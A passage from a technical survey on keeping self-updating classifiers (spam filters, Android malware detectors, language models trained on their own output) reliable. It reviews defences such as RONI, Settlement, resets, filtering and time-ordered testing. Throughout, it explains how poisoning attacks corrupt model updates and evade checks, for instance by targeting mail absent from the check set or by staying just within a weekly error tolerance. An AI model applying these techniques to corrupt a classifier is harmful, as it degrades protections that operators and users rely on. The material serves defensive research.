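Relying on either effect as a defence would be risky, because an attacker who knows about them can choose a moderate change or insert fewer poisoned programs. Yang and colleagues never combined the attacks on the two stand-ins, and a change designed to fool both might work better than either attack alone. In the poisoning tests, every program added at retraining came from the attacker. A real update would also contain genuine new software, which might make the poisoning more or less effective. The researchers compared the attacker's programs with a cut-off from a month without attacks, so they did not test whether an attacker could fill the analyst's 500 places with strange but harmless decoys.

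## Checks on an update before it is kept

A drift alarm is a reason to update the classifier, but the update may not help. A spam filter's weights are only a table of numbers, so the operator can save a copy, try the update and restore the copy if the update does harm. Recognising harm is harder, because the operator can't detect it by checking whether the filter agrees with its own labels. A useful check needs *independent evidence*, which is data whose content and labels the adapting classifier did not influence.

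### Trying out one message at a time

Nelson and colleagues designed such a check against their dictionary attack on SpamBayes. They call it RONI, for "Reject On Negative Impact". It tests each message Q before the filter trains on it:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing training mail as a small training set, and 50 as a check set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus Q.
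3. Count the errors that each filter makes on the check set.
4. Repeat this with new random draws, five times in all, and average the difference.
5. If Q makes the filter significantly worse, leave it out of the training data.

The training set is tiny so that the effect of one message is visible. Suppose a word occurs in a tenth of legitimate mail and never in spam. One attack message containing the word raises the word's spam score from 0.25 to 0.48 in a filter trained on ten messages of each kind, but only from 0.001 to 0.003 in a filter trained on 5,000 of each.

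Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 105 dictionary attack messages and 120 ordinary spam messages. Without the message being tested, the small filter delivered roughly 25 of the legitimate messages in the check set. On average, training on each attack message reduced that number by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these two numbers catches all of the attack messages and rejects none of the ordinary ones, but the test was small and the gap fairly narrow. The check takes ten short rounds of training per message, and it needs a pool of old mail that the attacker hasn't already poisoned.

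RONI fails against the focused attack because the check set contains only old mail. Spam filled with the words of a competitor's bid raises the scores of those words, but hardly any of the 50 old messages contain them, so the error count barely changes. An operator who knew which future mail mattered most could add similar old messages, such as last year's bids, to the check set, but few operators could list everything an attacker might want to block.

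RONI would probably also miss a dictionary attack that spreads its words over thousands of messages of normal length. Each message would do about as much damage in the test as ordinary spam, and RONI never tests them together.

### Trying out a whole update

Luo and colleagues built a similar check for language models that train on their own text, where the loop between the model's output and its next update causes most of the harm. Their method, *Settlement*, holds back each proposed update δ until a new passage q of human-written text arrives. It then computes

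A = L(q; W) − L(q; W + δ)

where W is the current set of weights and L is the prediction loss. Settlement keeps the update if A is zero or more, which means that the model predicts the passage at least as well with the update as without it. If no new passage arrives, it uses saved human text.

| Model | Harm when keeping every update | Harm with Settlement | Updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 3.18 nats | 0.07 nats | 22 of 936 |
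| 760M | 1.26 nats | −0.02 nats | 18 of 312 |

The harm is the final loss compared with that of a model that discarded every update it made on its own text. Neither Settlement figure differs reliably from zero, though the larger model's figure comes from only four books.

Settlement got close to zero by rejecting 98% of the updates in the smaller model and 94% in the larger, as the last column of the table shows. This qualifies its success, because a rule that rejected every update would score exactly zero. To show that Settlement can also keep useful updates, Luo and colleagues gave the smaller model a stream of purely human-written text. Settlement kept 89 of 113 updates and lowered the loss by 0.053 nats compared with making no updates, slightly more than the 0.045 from keeping them all.

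They also tried Settlement on an agent that learns from its own actions in a simulated online shop, using the task reward as the check. The agent completed 18.5% of tasks with Settlement, 16.0% with no updates and 10.5% when it kept every update. Settlement kept 10 of 180 updates, so a few of the agent's updates may have been useful. But the gain over no updates is small and is based on five runs.

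The order of the tests matters too, because updates that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a weight is 0, its best value is 1 and the loss is the squared distance between them. An update of +1.5 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.25, so it passes. Three such updates each pass when tested against the original weight, but together they move it to 4.5 and raise the loss to 12.25. Luo and colleagues saw this with real updates. All 113 updates from a human-written stream passed separate tests against the same starting weights, yet applying their sum left the loss 1.09 nats higher than making no updates. Settlement avoids this by testing each update on top of those it has already accepted. In the example, it would reject the second +1.5, which raises the loss from 0.25 to 4.

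Settlement requires knowing which text is human-written. If the labels for this are reliable, the simpler rule of learning only from human text works slightly better. When Luo and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels, Settlement did clearly better than the simpler rule once about 39% of them were wrong.

### Going back to an earlier state

Resets don't require the operator to judge individual updates. The operator saves a trusted set of weights and restores it on a schedule, so any error or poison that updates introduce lasts only until the next reset.

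In the smaller of the two language models, resetting the adapted weights after every eight chunks of text reduced the harm from 3.01 nats to 0.175, while resetting after every 32 chunks left 1.92 nats, or 64% of the harm. Resets also erase useful learning. On human-written text, continuous updating improved the loss by 0.085 nats, and resetting every eight chunks preserved 44.1% of that improvement.

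Resets also limit an attacker. Each poisoned input moves the centre of the earlier fixed-step anomaly detector by 0.01 radii. If the operator resets the detector after every 80 inputs, the attacker can't move the centre by more than 0.8 radii. However, the attacker can start again after each reset, and the detector also loses what it learned from honest data.

The trusted state goes out of date as the data drifts. The language-model experiment doesn't show this because its human text did not drift. In the rotated-digits experiment, self-training worked only when the network went through the intermediate stages in order. Resetting to the original weights just before the final stage would have erased nearly all of the progress, and the network could not have regained it from the remaining data. The RDumb method did well with resets because its network could adapt again from the start each time.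 When the data has drifted too far for that, the operator has to decide that a later state deserves the same trust and save that one instead.

### Mixing in outside data

An operator can add examples from a source that the classifier doesn't control, rather than undo the updates. Luo and colleagues kept every update but replaced some of the 105 chunks written by the smaller model with human-written ones.

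| Human-written chunks | Placement | Longest run of the model's own chunks | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 105 | 100% |
| 5 | even | 17 | 87% |
| 11 | even | 8 | 37% |
| 21 | even | 4 | 7% |
| 33 | even | 3 | 6% |
| 33 | in bursts | 12 | 60% |

The spacing of the human-written chunks mattered about as much as their number. The model did worse on average with 33 chunks in bursts than with 11 evenly spaced ones, although the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. Increasing the number of evenly spaced chunks from 21 to 33 made almost no difference.

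If spam filters behave similarly, an operator who can pay for 300 labels a month should get ten a day rather than one large batch at the end of the month. The exact percentages will differ, but frequent correction would still give wrong pseudo-labels less time to lead to more wrong ones.

The drawback is the amount of outside data needed. In this experiment, a fifth of the stream had to be human-written to remove most of the harm, and real classifiers rarely have true labels for a fifth of their inputs. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Android malware, cites estimates that more than 300,000 new malicious samples appear each month and that one analyst can review about 80 a day. At that rate, reviewing them all would take about 125 analysts working every day.

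### Spending human labels where they matter

When labels are that scarce, it matters which samples are labeled. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) simulated a detector that gets a fixed number of human labels each month, retrains and then classifies the next month's apps. A classifier trained once, on apps from 2012, missed 38% of the malware on average over the following years.

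The usual way to choose samples is to pick those with the least confident predictions. Chen and colleagues instead train a network to place each app at a point, with malware from the same family very close together, different malware families fairly close, and harmless apps far from all malware. A new app counts as uncertain if its position fits badly with the known apps of its predicted class. This method should flag a new malware family even if the classifier would have been confident about it.

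The table compares the average F1 scores of their method with those of a linear SVM that picks the least confident predictions.

| Labels per month | APIGraph, SVM | APIGraph, Chen and colleagues | AndroZoo, SVM | AndroZoo, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.7% | 89.2% | 63.4% | 79.9% |
| 100 | 88.4% | 90.4% | 68.3% | 80.1% |
| 200 | 88.5% | 92.7% | 70.2% | 80.5% |
| 400 | 89.0% | 93.5% | 74.1% | 85.8% |

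Fifty labels a month is only about 1% of the apps in a typical month of APIGraph, but it improves the score a lot. Without any new labels, the ADAPT method from the section on self-training scored 73.2% on APIGraph over the same months. That comparison somewhat overstates the value of the labels, since the two methods use different classifiers. The best AndroZoo score is also less impressive than it looks, because 400 labels covered nearly a third of that dataset's roughly 1,300 apps a month in 2021.

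The simulated analyst also had an unrealistic advantage. Chen and colleagues took the labels from VirusTotal long after the apps appeared, assuming that its verdicts become correct over time. A real analyst has to decide at once, and Haque and colleagues note that security vendors can take weeks to agree on a new variant.

Good results on one dataset may not last over a longer period. Haque and colleagues report that Chen's method, which scored 92.4% on seven years of APIGraph, fell to 43% on LAMDA and 30% on another dataset, each covering twelve years. CITADEL, which combines human labels with pseudo-labels, scored 77.7% and 44.9% on those datasets, respectively. It gets each pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy of an app, then trains on a heavily altered copy. If the heavier changes remove a familiar feature, the detector must learn the label from the unfamiliar ones that remain.

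MORPH also combines human labels with pseudo-labels. Alam and colleagues first replaced every other monthly round of 100 human labels with a round of pseudo-labels, which halved the number of human labelling rounds and left performance about the same. They then added pseudo-labels to Chen's method for apps the analysts hadn't examined, which raised its F1 score by 3.46% at 100 human labels a month. They conclude that human labels can reduce self-poisoning. In the later ADAPT paper, they likewise describe pseudo-labels as a way to delay the effects of drift, though labelled data may eventually become necessary.

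In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026), analysts label selected programs and the detector retrains on those labels before it assigns pseudo-labels to the rest. By then the detector has trained on some of the new malware, so it should make fewer early mistakes for later rounds to amplify. On Android and Windows data, combining human labels and pseudo-labels in this way required up to 90% fewer human labels than labelling every program, with comparable detection.

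All of these methods can miss confident errors. The fake invoice's score of 0.07 is well inside the range for legitimate mail, so selecting only the least certain messages for labeling would never include it. A simple precaution is to choose part of the sample at random. If 5% of delivered messages are spam that the filter confidently accepts, a random sample of 50 delivered messages has a 92% chance of including at least one. The drawback is that most of these labels will go to messages the filter already classifies correctly.

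### Limiting the influence of single examples

An operator with no trusted labels for new data can still limit how much any one example changes the weights. Suppose that in a batch of ten messages, nine would each raise a weight by 0.1 and the attacker's would lower it by 5. The plain average is −0.41, so the attacker's message reverses the direction of the update. *Clipping* every contribution to the range from −0.2 to +0.2 makes the average +0.07. *Trimming*, which drops the highest and lowest contributions before averaging, makes it +0.10.

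Clipping and trimming are less effective against several moderate messages. Suppose three of the ten messages come from the attacker and each would lower the weight by 0.2. Clipping changes none of the messages, and the average change in the weight is +0.01. With trimming, the average is +0.025. In both cases, the attacker has almost stopped the weight from moving.

Making all updates smaller isn't a good substitute for a check, because it slows good learning as well as bad. When Luo and colleagues cut every update to a quarter of its size, 78% of the harm from self-generated text remained, and so did 74% of the benefit from human-written text. At a sixteenth of the size, 32% of the harm and 45% of the benefit remained.

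*Filtering* drops suspicious examples entirely. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, asked when this can stop an attacker who knows the filtering rule. Their classifier is a logistic regression that updates by online gradient descent, and they compare three rules:

- The *norm* filter rejects an example if its feature list x is too long, with ‖x‖ above a limit.
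- The *centroid* filter rejects it if it is too far from the average of its class.
- The *slab* filter measures that distance only along the line between the averages of the two classes.

The last two rules take their averages from clean data that the attacker can't alter.

The rule's limit can decide whether an attack succeeds, as an example with one feature shows. Let x measure how much a message reads like an advertisement, on a scale where spam averages +3 and legitimate mail −3. The classifier's weight on x is 1, and the attacker wants to make it negative. Training on spam moves the weight in the direction of x, so the attacker needs spam with a negative x, which reads like ordinary mail. If the filter accepts spam up to 4 away from the average, a message at −1 passes. With a step size of 0.1, 17 such messages make the weight negative if no clean mail arrives in between. If the filter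 accepts only spam within 2 of the average, all spam that passes has an x of at least 1 and can only raise the weight. If the same limit applies to legitimate mail, the attacker can't make the weight negative with any number of messages.

The norm filter does not give this protection. A limit of 4 on the size of x rejects almost no normal mail, but it allows spam at −4, and three such messages are enough to make the weight negative. With a limit of 0.1, the attacker would need about 195 messages, but the filter would also reject almost all real mail. Wang and colleagues prove that under the norm filter, a simple attack always gets close to its target quickly. Under the other two filters, attacks can be easy, impossible or somewhere in between, depending on how strict the limit is and which way the attacker wants to move the weights.

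The harm an attack does before the stream ends also depends on how hard the task is. Wang and colleagues give two extreme cases, both using the norm filter and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. With a single feature that always reveals the class, the attacker can't cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. With 10,000 features and only one in each clean example, the attacker can almost always cause errors on at least half of the first million. On average, 1,000 poisoned examples arrive between two clean examples of the same feature. Each poisoned example can push all 10,000 weights the wrong way by up to 0.01, so together they can shift each weight by up to 10, while the clean example corrects one weight by at most 1. A spam filter with a large vocabulary of rare words is close to this second case.

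In experiments on four datasets with 10% of the stream poisoned, the slab filter worked best and the norm filter worst. Error was usually lowest when the limits kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples. Stricter limits rejected too much useful data. The attackers in these experiments tried to make the classifier wrong in general, and Wang and colleagues left attacks on particular inputs to later work. They also point to attacks by Koh and colleagues (2018) that break several similar filters when all the training data is available in advance.

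### When the trusted data is out of date

The one-feature example also shows how a strict filter can hinder learning when the data drifts. If real spammers start writing messages that read like ordinary mail, their spam has a negative x as well. The filter that accepts only spam within 2 of the old average excludes these messages from training, although their labels are correct and the classifier needs to learn from them. Trimming has the same drawback, because the first few messages of a new campaign look like outliers.

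A check set can go stale in the same way. Suppose an operator assembled and carefully labelled one in January, and it contains nine genuine emails with the word "invoice" and one fake. In June, fake invoices become common, and a sample of mail of the same size contains nine genuine invoices and 30 fake ones. The current filter delivers every email with the word, while the proposed update would block them all. The two versions agree on all other mail, and the operator considers blocking a genuine email as bad as delivering a fake one.

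| Check set | Errors of the current filter | Errors after the update | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January mail | 1 | 9 | Reject |
| June mail | 30 | 9 | Keep |
| Both together | 31 | 18 | Keep |

A check against the January set would reject an update that removes 21 of the 30 errors on June mail, even though the labels on the set's messages are all still correct. In this example, the update is kept only if at least 28% of the check set is recent.

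A harmful update can also pass the check if the test set is stale. If the company's Lisbon office opened in March, the January set contains no mail in Portuguese, so an update that blocks all Portuguese mail causes no new errors on it. The focused attack gets past RONI for the same reason, because the mail it targets is missing from the set RONI tests on.

Minnei and colleagues propose a stability score that could reveal such ageing. They test whether each feature is significantly associated with malware (+1), with harmless software (−1) or with neither (0), in the training data and again in newer data. A feature scores 1 if it has the same association in both, −1 if its association reverses or is present in only one, and 0 if it has none in either. The stability score is the average over all features. If six features out of ten keep their association, one reverses, one loses it and two never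 had any, the score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. An operator could compare a check set with recent data in this way, but would need labels for the recent data.

Those labels have to come from people, and the messages may come from the attacker. A random sample of current mail is the best guard against staleness, but a spammer who sends a third of the mail also writes about a third of the sample. Even if every label is correct, the spammer can send large amounts of blatant spam that any version of the filter would catch, which leaves less room in the sample for the messages on which two versions differ. Small samples can miss a bad update even without an attacker. If an update breaks 1% of mail, a check set of 50 messages will contain none of the errors 61% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for a set of 500.

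An attacker can also design an update to pass the check. The trigger attack on test-time adaptation changes the labels assigned to images that contain a particular patch, so the error rate on a check set without the patch would barely change. An attacker can also do damage slowly, staying within the check's tolerance each time. Suppose an operator allows each weekly update to raise the error rate by up to half a percentage point, so that noise doesn't cause good updates to be rejected, and then compares the next update with the new weights. An attacker who uses the full allowance every week adds five points to the error rate in ten weeks without failing a check. Also comparing each update with the weights from ten weeks earlier, on recent mail, would reveal the accumulated damage, but the operator would then have to work out which of the ten updates to undo.

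## Testing reliability when the data and the attacker respond

To check one update, a tester compares two versions of a filter on the same mail. Judging a filter that keeps updating for months is harder, and *cross-validation*, the standard way to test classifiers, makes such a filter look better than it is. In cross-validation, the tester shuffles old examples and divides them into, say, ten parts, then trains on nine and tests on the tenth, repeating this until every part has been the test set once.

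Suppose a campaign of 200 near-identical fake invoices began in June. If the tester shuffles the year's mail and holds out a tenth for testing, about 180 of the fakes end up in the training set and 20 in the test set. The filter easily recognises those 20 because it was trained on the others, but the filter in use at the start of June had not been trained on any.

### Keeping the test in time order

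Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured this effect on 129,728 Android apps. They set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period come from the same months. Otherwise, a classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
3. The test data contains a realistic share of malware, which they put at about 10% for Android.

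The table compares each detector's F1 score in cross-validation with its score when trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones. MaMaDroid uses patterns in an app's calls to system functions, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The last two rows come from Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), who extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps.

| Detector and period | Shuffled | In time order |
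|---|---|---|
| Drebin, 2014 to 2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid, 2014 to 2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin, 2014 to 2018 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| DeepDrebin, 2014 to 2018 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Shuffling also gave the detectors in the first two rows roughly twice as many training apps, which may explain part of the difference.

Breaking the third rule can completely hide the damage. With the apps in time order, a version of MaMaDroid trained mostly on malware scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were.

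To summarise performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues use the *area under time*, or AUT. If f₁, …, f_N are the scores in N successive months, then

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] · Σ (fₖ + fₖ₊₁)/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. A detector that scores 0.7 every month has the same AUT, so a tester should publish the monthly scores as well.

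### What newer malware tests find

A test can follow all three rules and still give misleading results. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) trained Drebin on harmless apps from one group of app stores and malware from another. It scored 0.90 on new apps from the same sources but only 0.08 when they swapped the sources, so it had mostly learned to recognise the stores.

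The choice of training year also affects test results. On one dataset, DeepDrebin's AUT for the following year ranged from 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the training year. Another detector, MalScan, beat Drebin in one of four such tests and lost the other three. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average and standard deviation over several training periods.

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten detectors on Hypercube, a dataset released by Chow and colleagues that contains only Google Play apps. The detectors received 400 new labels a month, but the best average F1 over 30 months was 43.5%. Every detector lost between 0.81 and 1.61 percentage points a month.

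On APIGraph, which supplied several of the results in earlier sections, the best score with 400 labels a month was 92.9%, and scores hardly changed over time. Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps come from Google Play, while most of its malware comes from a separate malware collection. It also includes only malware that at least 15 antivirus programs recognise, whereas Hypercube requires only two. Both choices probably make APIGraph easier to classify, although the two datasets also cover different years.

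Performance also declined in other recent tests. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues report in *McNdroid* (2026) that detectors get worse as the gap between training and test data grows. In *Moirae* (2026), DroidEvolver's F1 score fell from 91.7% on apps from 2017 to 60.2% on apps from 2021, though that paper promotes a rival detector.

### Testing on a stream

*Test-then-train* evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, tests a classifier that updates by using each example twice. The classifier first predicts the example's label, which counts towards its score, and then trains on the example. Herzog and colleagues used a monthly version, in which each detector classified a month's apps before it received any of their labels.

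This test usually supplies every label immediately. Suppose spammers send 50 fake invoices a day for ten days, and the filter needs 20 labelled examples to recognise them. With immediate labels, it misses 20 of the 500 messages. If labels take three days to arrive, it misses about 170. The tester should therefore release each label only when the classifier would have received it in real use.

A program that ignores the content of messages can also score well if it receives the correct label right after each prediction. If spam comes in bursts, so that nine messages out of ten are in the same class as the one before, a program that always predicts the correct label of the previous message is right 90% of the time.

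Labels settled in hindsight, like those in Chen and colleagues' test, cause a similar problem. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to stabilize, so a tester should score the classifier with the settled verdicts but not train it on them during the test.

Missing labels also distort the score. In the Hypercube test, the 400 apps the best detector was least certain about made up 11.7% of a month's apps on average, but contained 30.6% of the errors. An operator who calculated the error rate from those 400 alone would get roughly 2.6 times the true figure. Reports from users who read only their inbox can make the error rate look too low, as in the earlier example where the measured rate was 2% and the true rate was 11%. Herzog and colleagues avoided this by scoring the detectors on all the apps, including those whose labels the detectors never received.

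### Why replaying a log is not enough

An operator can test a new filter on last month's mail, but the log of that mail contains only the labels and reactions that the old filter produced.

Suppose the old filter blocks messages that score 2 or more. Users correctly label everything it delivers, and nobody opens the spam folder. The table shows a typical day. The operator doesn't know the spam figures in the last two rows.

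| Score | Messages | Spam among them | Labels in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 600 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 to 2 | 100 | 60 | Yes |
| 2 to 3 | 100 | 70 | No |
| 3 or more | 200 | 195 | No |

The old filter delivers 70 spam messages and blocks 35 legitimate ones, which makes 105 errors.

Raising the threshold to 3 would deliver 100 messages that the filter now blocks, 70 of them spam and 30 legitimate, so the filter would make 40 more errors. The operator can't learn this from the log, because it has no labels for those 100 messages. If the operator leaves them out, the two thresholds look equally good. If the operator treats the old filter's verdicts as true labels, the new threshold appears to cause 100 more errors.

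The log does have all the labels needed to evaluate lowering the threshold to 1. The filter would block another 60 spam messages and 40 legitimate ones, reducing the errors from 105 to 85. But this assumes that spammers keep sending the same messages. If they add enough good words to get 50 of the 60 below the new threshold, the filter makes 135 errors, 30 more than before. A larger log would not show this, since spammers had no reason to add those words while the threshold was 2.

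Replay is even less reliable when the filter updates. If the new filter delivers a message that the old one blocked, the new filter should receive a label that the log doesn't contain. That label would have changed its weights and therefore its later decisions.

Malware datasets usually have labels for every app, whatever the detector decided, so missing labels needn't be a problem. But the time-ordered tests above replay recorded data, so no malware author could respond to the detector.

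### Alternatives to replay

**Randomised exceptions.** The operator can deliver a random 2% of the messages that the filter would block, and count each label from them 50 times. In the example, the operator would deliver 180 of these messages in 30 days, about 21 of them legitimate, and estimate that the filter wrongly blocks about 1,050 messages a month, give or take about 200. Users would also receive about 159 extra spam messages. Because spammers still face the old threshold, the exceptions don't show how they would respond to a new one.

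The operator can simulate the spammers and let them react to each version of the filter. This does not affect users, but the result depends on the reaction the operator assumes. In the example, lowering the threshold to 1 reduces errors only if fewer than 20 of the 60 spam messages get past the filter in a new disguise. Reporting this break-even point is more informative than assuming a single reaction.

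**A held-out population.** The operator can give the new filter to a random group of users while the others keep the old one. This shows how users respond to the new filter, but not how spammers would respond if everybody had it, because spammers usually write to both groups and adapt to the filter most people have. In the earlier example of lenient and strict filters, comparing the groups would always favour the strict filter, even though switching everybody to it tripled the error rate. Switching everybody for a few weeks could reveal the rise, but only if spammers adapted within that time and nothing else important changed.

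### What a test should report

The simplest comparison is with a *frozen classifier*, which trains once and never updates. Without it, a tester can't tell whether updating helped. Comparing with a classifier that receives every true label shows how much better the updates could have been. Pendlebury and colleagues report both comparisons, along with results for detectors that received labels only for the apps they were least certain about. The table shows AUT over two years.

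| Labels over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 709 (1% of apps) | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| 71,988 (all) | 0.818 | 0.679 |

For Drebin, using 1% of the labels gave more than half the improvement of using all of them. But the frozen classifier used for comparison has to be a good one. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in MaMaDroid's original training data from 10% to 50%, the frozen version's AUT rose from 0.317 to 0.527 with no new labels. Comparing an updating detector with the weaker frozen version would overstate the benefit of updating.

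Evaluators should test on a long stream, because the language models that trained on their own text showed little harm for roughly the first 8,000 tokens. Evaluators should also repeat the test and report each run separately, since the aggressive version of EATA collapsed in four of eight runs and an average would hide that.

Researchers need to report errors separately for each class. The same change in training data, this time to 25% malware, raised DeepDrebin's AUT only from 0.64 to 0.65. But false alarms more than doubled, from 968 to 2,284, while missed malware fell from 3,291 to 2,346. An operator would probably reject that change if many false alarms were likely to make users switch off the detector.

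After the stream ends, the tester should also retest the classifier on the original data, because some adapted networks could no longer recognise undamaged photographs. This test should use only old examples whose labels still apply, since real drift can lower the score on old data without any fault in the classifier. For example, a filter that has learned that the traveller no longer wants her newsletter should block last year's copies, even though they were labelled as wanted.

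The attacker in the test should know the update rule and the operator's checks. Against CoTTA, a simple adjustment raised an attack's success rate from about 13% to 41%. Testing the classifier without its checks can also mislead, since some changes that fooled a malware classifier failed when a drift detector was added.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, come closer to such a test than most malware studies. They run updating detectors through the same 30 months twice, with and without an attack. The attacker copies working code from harmless apps into malware, much as spammers add good words. MalSets, the detector they propose, keeps the highest value that any feature gives to each of its internal measurements, rather than adding up the evidence as a linear filter does. Its malware score can never fall when one of these values rises, so adding code can't lower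 the score. None of the five kinds of attack got past MalSets, even when the attacker knew its design. However, the attackers could only add code, not remove or disguise it. Their aim was also evasion, so the result doesn't show how MalSets would perform against an attacker who submits apps to corrupt its next update.
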